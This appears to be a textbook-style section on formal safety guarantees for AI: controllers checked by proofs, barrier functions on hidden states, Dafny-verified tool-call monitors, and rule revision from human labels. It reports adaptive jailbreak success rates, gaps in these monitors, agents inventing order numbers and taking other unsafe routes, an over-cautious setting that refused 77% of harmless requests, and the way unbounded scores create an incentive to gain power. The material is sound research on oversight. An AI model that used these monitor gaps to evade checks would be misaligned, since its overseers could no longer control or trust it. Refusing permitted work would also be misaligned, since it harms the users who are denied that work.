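*A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) describes a plan, named Safeguarded AI, for how this might work with very powerful AI. People would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything they value. A powerful AI would search for a controller for the task, much smaller than itself, and submit it with a proof. People would review the specification and the concepts in the world model, and a verified checker would examine the proof. The controller would run for a limited time, after which people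 could change course. The AI's score would stop rising once the probability of success reached, say, 98%, because an AI that can always score higher by making success more certain has a reason to gain power.

This is the same loop between learner and checker on a much larger scale. The designer does not have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker is sound and the specification and model are correct.

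#### Is an adequate world model possible?

One reader of Dalrymple's essay objected that the state space would be too large to check. The checker would either miss some states or have to group them coarsely, making the result depend on the quality of the grouping. Dalrymple replied that a coarse grouping can still give a sound bound. Suppose a model treats all normal conditions of a water network as one group, and the best provable limit on the chance of failure is 2% in any month. The guaranteed chance of a year without failure is then 0.98¹², or 78%. If a finer model lowers the monthly limit to 0.1%, the guarantee rises to 98.8%. When the bound is too loose, people do not use the controller, so they lose its benefits but stay safe.

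Dalrymple does not expect existing checkers to scale, and agrees that building the world model is "the hard part". The reply also covers only imprecision within the model. If the model leaves out an effect, as the dry-road model left out rain, the bound does not account for it.

Dalrymple argues that the scientific laws governing physical processes will still hold even if AI changes the world dramatically. Human behaviour has no comparably reliable laws, so the model would leave most of it unconstrained. This creates the same problem as the pedestrian at the roadside. If the model allows all residents to open every tap at once, no controller can guarantee the water pressure.

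#### Can anyone define harm?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and suggests using several specifications at once. Another reader of Dalrymple's essay raised the case of AI-generated persuasion that causes mass delusion. A specification that forbids this would have to distinguish misleading arguments from good ones, which seems to require a theory of what people ought to believe.

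Dalrymple answered that the AI would submit only factual proofs about controllers, and that people would settle questions of value beforehand. A penalty for diverging from the normal course of events would also discourage propaganda. The reader then asked how to define this penalty, since every useful action changes the future in many small ways. No one in the discussion answered this question.

People would also have to agree on a specification. Dalrymple suggests a bargaining rule in which the AI follows one randomly chosen person's wishes if people fail to agree. A third reader objected that this rewards extremists. If a few people would use the AI to torture everyone they consider a heretic, everyone else would have to make large concessions to avoid the risk that one of those extremists is chosen.

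#### From code to the world

A proof about a program also does not, by itself, establish what effects the program will have. Engineers could connect the car's proof to a real road by measuring its brakes, but no comparable test exists for an AI system's effect on an election. The proposal is most convincing for limited tasks with measurable physics. Applying it to society as a whole would require a world model that nobody has built yet.

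### Safe sets inside a language model

Researchers have also tried to define safe sets using the numbers a model computes internally. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which carries information about the text so far.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent's safety depends on a series of actions and their consequences. Most existing guardrails judge the text of an output and block it if it looks harmful. Blocking can be unsafe, because a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent driving refuses to steer around it.

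They therefore want a guardrail that works like a safety filter, with a monitor that predicts failures and a fallback policy that avoids them. Suppose a shopping agent must keep a user's balance above £1,000 to cover a month's living costs. The balance is £1,500, but the agent has placed a £700 order that it cannot cancel. The current state is permitted, with a margin of £500, but the margin will fall to −£200 when the shop takes the money. Like the car 5 metres from the wall, the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

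The definitions are those of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, applied to the agent's internal state. Since nobody can calculate the value function exactly for a language model, Pandya and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning. The network learns a value Q for each action from the rule

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ × min(ℓ, best next Q),

where ℓ is the margin after the action and γ is a number just below 1. The exact rule has γ = 1, but standard learning methods need a smaller value to converge.

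This introduces an error even if the network learns perfectly. In the shopping example, if the shop takes the money k steps after the next state, Q is 500 − 700γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, Q is −10 for k = 3, so the monitor correctly labels the state as unsafe. For k = 4, Q is +41, so the monitor labels a doomed state as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

Pandya and colleagues tested the guardrail in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. It recognised unsafe behaviour more accurately than text-based guardrails without reducing task performance, and the same guardrail worked with different language models. However, the monitor and the fallback policy are both learned, so there is no proof that the set they protect is invariant.

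#### Barriers on hidden states

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply control barrier functions to the text a model generates. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. Collect safe and unsafe responses and record the hidden state at every token. All tokens in a response get the same label, so even a harmless opening phrase counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful.
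2. Train small networks b₁, b₂ and so on to be zero or more on the safe hidden states. On each unsafe state, at least one of them should be negative.
3. Merge them into one function, B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …).
4. While the model writes, check B at each token. If it is negative, make the smallest change to the hidden state's movement that satisfies the barrier condition: B must rise at a rate of at least −αB.

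The merged function B is never larger than the smallest individual function, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that all of them are at least zero. This condition can be slightly too strict. For example, with κ = 100 and two functions that both equal 0.005, B is about −0.002.

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition. A hidden state in the learned safe set therefore stays in the set at the next step, provided that a linear approximation describes how the hidden state moves. The guarantee is weak for states outside the set. At the standard setting, α = 0.01, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

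| | Pandya and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the safe set | learned from simulated outcomes | learned from labelled responses |
| Correction that keeps the system inside | learned | proved, under the straight-line approximation |
| Match between internal numbers and real harm | assumed | assumed |

Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers being correct and does not cover the worst case for generated text. A hidden state can lie inside the learned set even when the text is harmful.

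The table shows what share of attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded. "Standard" attempts used nine methods that also supplied training data, and "adaptive" attempts used methods that adjust to the defended model.

| Model | Standard, without | Standard, with BarrierSteer | Adaptive, without | Adaptive, with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
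| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

General knowledge scores barely changed, but Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. With a stronger correction (α = 1), only 2.7% of adaptive attempts on Qwen succeeded, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution.

Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. On average, a single barrier reduced Qwen's rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7%, and combining all 14 reduced it to 0.9%.

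### Formal rules for tool calls

Tool calls are easier to specify than harmful sentences because software can record each call's name, inputs and result. The state can then be the log of calls so far, and a specification can define which logs are permitted. For example, an airline's policy might require that before every cancellation, the log contains a check of the same reservation confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

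He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine such rules with plans that a program checks in advance:

1. Once for each field of work, a language model translates the written policy into formulas, and people check and correct them.
2. For each request, the agent writes a plan in the form of a flowchart, with tool calls and the conditions for making them.
3. The Dafny proof checker examines the plan. Every call has to meet the tool's requirements, the plan must never get stuck, and every route through it has to obey the formulas. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message and tries again, up to eight times.
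4. While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the log and the formulas, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent what it can do instead.

In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate its age and cancel it if it is less than 24 hours old. The checker rejects this plan before the agent calls any tools, because one path through it cancels the reservation without checking whether any of its flights have already been flown.

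The monitor works like a safety filter whose backup action is to stop. An empty log breaks no rule about what must come before a cancellation, and the monitor accepts a call only if the log with that call added is still permitted. By induction, the log always satisfies such rules, whatever the language model proposes.

Some rules require a later action, such as "after writing a file, read it back to check it". The monitor cannot enforce these rules by blocking calls, because an agent that stops after writing the file still breaks the rule. The plan checker makes sure that every successful route includes the later step.

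He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows the weakest and strongest results on the airline tasks, measured as the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and task | No guardrail | Best of three other guardrails | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
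| GPT-5.4-mini, files and documents | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria allowed no rule violations, whereas the other guardrails allowed at least one in every set of tests. This result is weaker evidence than the success rates, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score 100%. Each set of tasks had between 24 and 41 formulas, and the team corrected some and added others while examining the results. If a formula misstates the airline's policy, Soteria will enforce the mistake and the count will not show it.

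The success rates depend on whether the agent completed the task, so they are better evidence that plans help. When the team removed the monitor on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed all the rules in only 80% of tasks, even with checked plans, so the guarantee comes from the monitor. The plans mostly help the agent finish its work, but they raise the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 per airline task with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail.

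*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes VeriGuard, which writes a policy as a program, proves it correct in advance and then uses it as a monitor. This requires a finite policy that someone has specified beforehand. Agent-C intervenes while the language model is writing a tool call and steers the model to a call that obeys the rules. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

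### Translating requirements into formulas

All these systems need someone to translate a written policy into formulas. Dantas and colleagues call this the main bottleneck. They report figures from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations on one benchmark were correct in meaning.

The benchmark's 145,918 examples describe simple planning tasks (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles) and contain no safety rules. The language model has to express the starting situation and the goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning programs. Because a task can be written correctly in many ways, a program converts the answer and the reference solution into graphs, adds facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs have the same structure.

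A PDDL program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers, and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right task. The highest share describing the right task, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the benchmark.

Many errors were about form. The models often declared object types in tasks that did not use them, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The models also date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues give the figures their lowest certainty rating.

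Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. About three in four of the solvable ones were wrong, so a planner's accepting a translation is little evidence that it has the right meaning. A safety checker likewise doesn't test whether a formula matches the policy, so a person still has to compare the two.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues also report that in one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes. The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), gives a less clear picture.

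Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action and could reject it. The 94.1% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the agent completed 21.5% of tasks but only 0.6% without a violation.

Without any checker, it completed 21.2% of tasks, none of them safely, so the checker did not cause the low rate of safe success. With the checker, GLM-4-9B even improved on the airline tasks, from 0.7% to 4.7%. The main problem was that the agents invented customer or order numbers instead of looking them up, even when nothing had been blocked. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of shop conversations.

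A checker that reads only text has difficulty recognising an invented number, and a single missed violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. Sah and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program that accepts a number only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. Soteria has rules like this. One requires a refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up.

The study shows that blocking alone seldom helps an agent find a safe way to finish. Agents with checkers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. But the near-zero rates depend on the models and checker tested. In the Soteria tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of the airline and shop tasks without breaking a rule, even with no guardrail.

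### Revising rules from approvals and rejections

Agents often ask their users to approve risky actions, and the answers could show where the agents' safety rules are wrong. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses this kind of feedback to revise existing rules, treating each disagreement between a rule and a person's label as a counterexample. A rule is too strict if it blocks a session that people labelled safe, and too loose if it allows one they labelled unsafe.

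The rules consist of yes-or-no tests, such as "makes a network call" or "deletes files". AutoSpec can edit a rule by adding or dropping a condition, adding an exception or adding an alternative. To choose an edit, AutoSpec first uses a logic solver to look for a small combination of tests that is true of the unsafe sessions the rules missed and false of the false alarms. It then tries the possible edits on all labelled sessions and keeps the best.

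Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10 unsafe and 15 safe sessions.

| Stage | Sessions the rule flags | Mistakes that prompt the next revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | any network call | flags nine safe sessions in which a package manager fetches software |
| First revision | any network call, except by a package manager | misses one session that sends credentials out through a separate program |
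| Second revision | the same, and any session that reads credentials and contacts an outside server | none that lead to a further edit |

After the first revision, nine of the twelve flagged sessions are unsafe. The second revision catches the remaining unsafe session, which the test for network calls had missed.

Ma and colleagues evaluated AutoSpec on 191 sessions of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged sessions that are unsafe and the share of unsafe sessions that the rules catch.

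| | Expert rules | After revision | Revised rules on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robots | 0.493 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

The last column is the most reliable. The middle column's household figures include all 52 unsafe sessions in the dataset, and both scores equal those on the sessions used for revision, although Ma and colleagues describe the column as results on separate test data. On new tasks, the rules missed about one in twelve unsafe code sessions and one in nine unsafe robot sessions.

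The labels came from people who annotated benchmark tasks and generated examples, so the experiment does not show how well AutoSpec handles hurried or mistaken approvals from users. AutoSpec also proves nothing about a revised rule, because the step that Ma and colleagues call verification only scores the rule on the labelled sessions.

F1 gives false alarms and missed dangers similar importance, which is questionable for a safety rule. The exception for package managers removes nine false alarms, but it also permits a package manager to fetch harmful software, which did not happen in any of the example's sessions. The section on human feedback describes a similar mistaken approval, in which a few safe cases are taken to justify a broad permission.

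A more cautious program could use the pessimistic set. In the second revision, the missed session read credentials and contacted an outside server, and the false alarms that the solver compared it with did neither. Either test alone would have separated them, so the labels do not determine which rule is right. AutoSpec flags a session only if both tests are true. A pessimistic rule would flag a session if either is true, and would drop a test only after people had approved enough sessions to rule it out.

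If an approval loosens a rule in a system like Soteria, the agent can keep using plans that have already been checked, because they still obey the rule. If a complaint tightens a rule, the monitor can enforce the new version immediately, but Dafny must recheck the stored plans before the agent relies on them.
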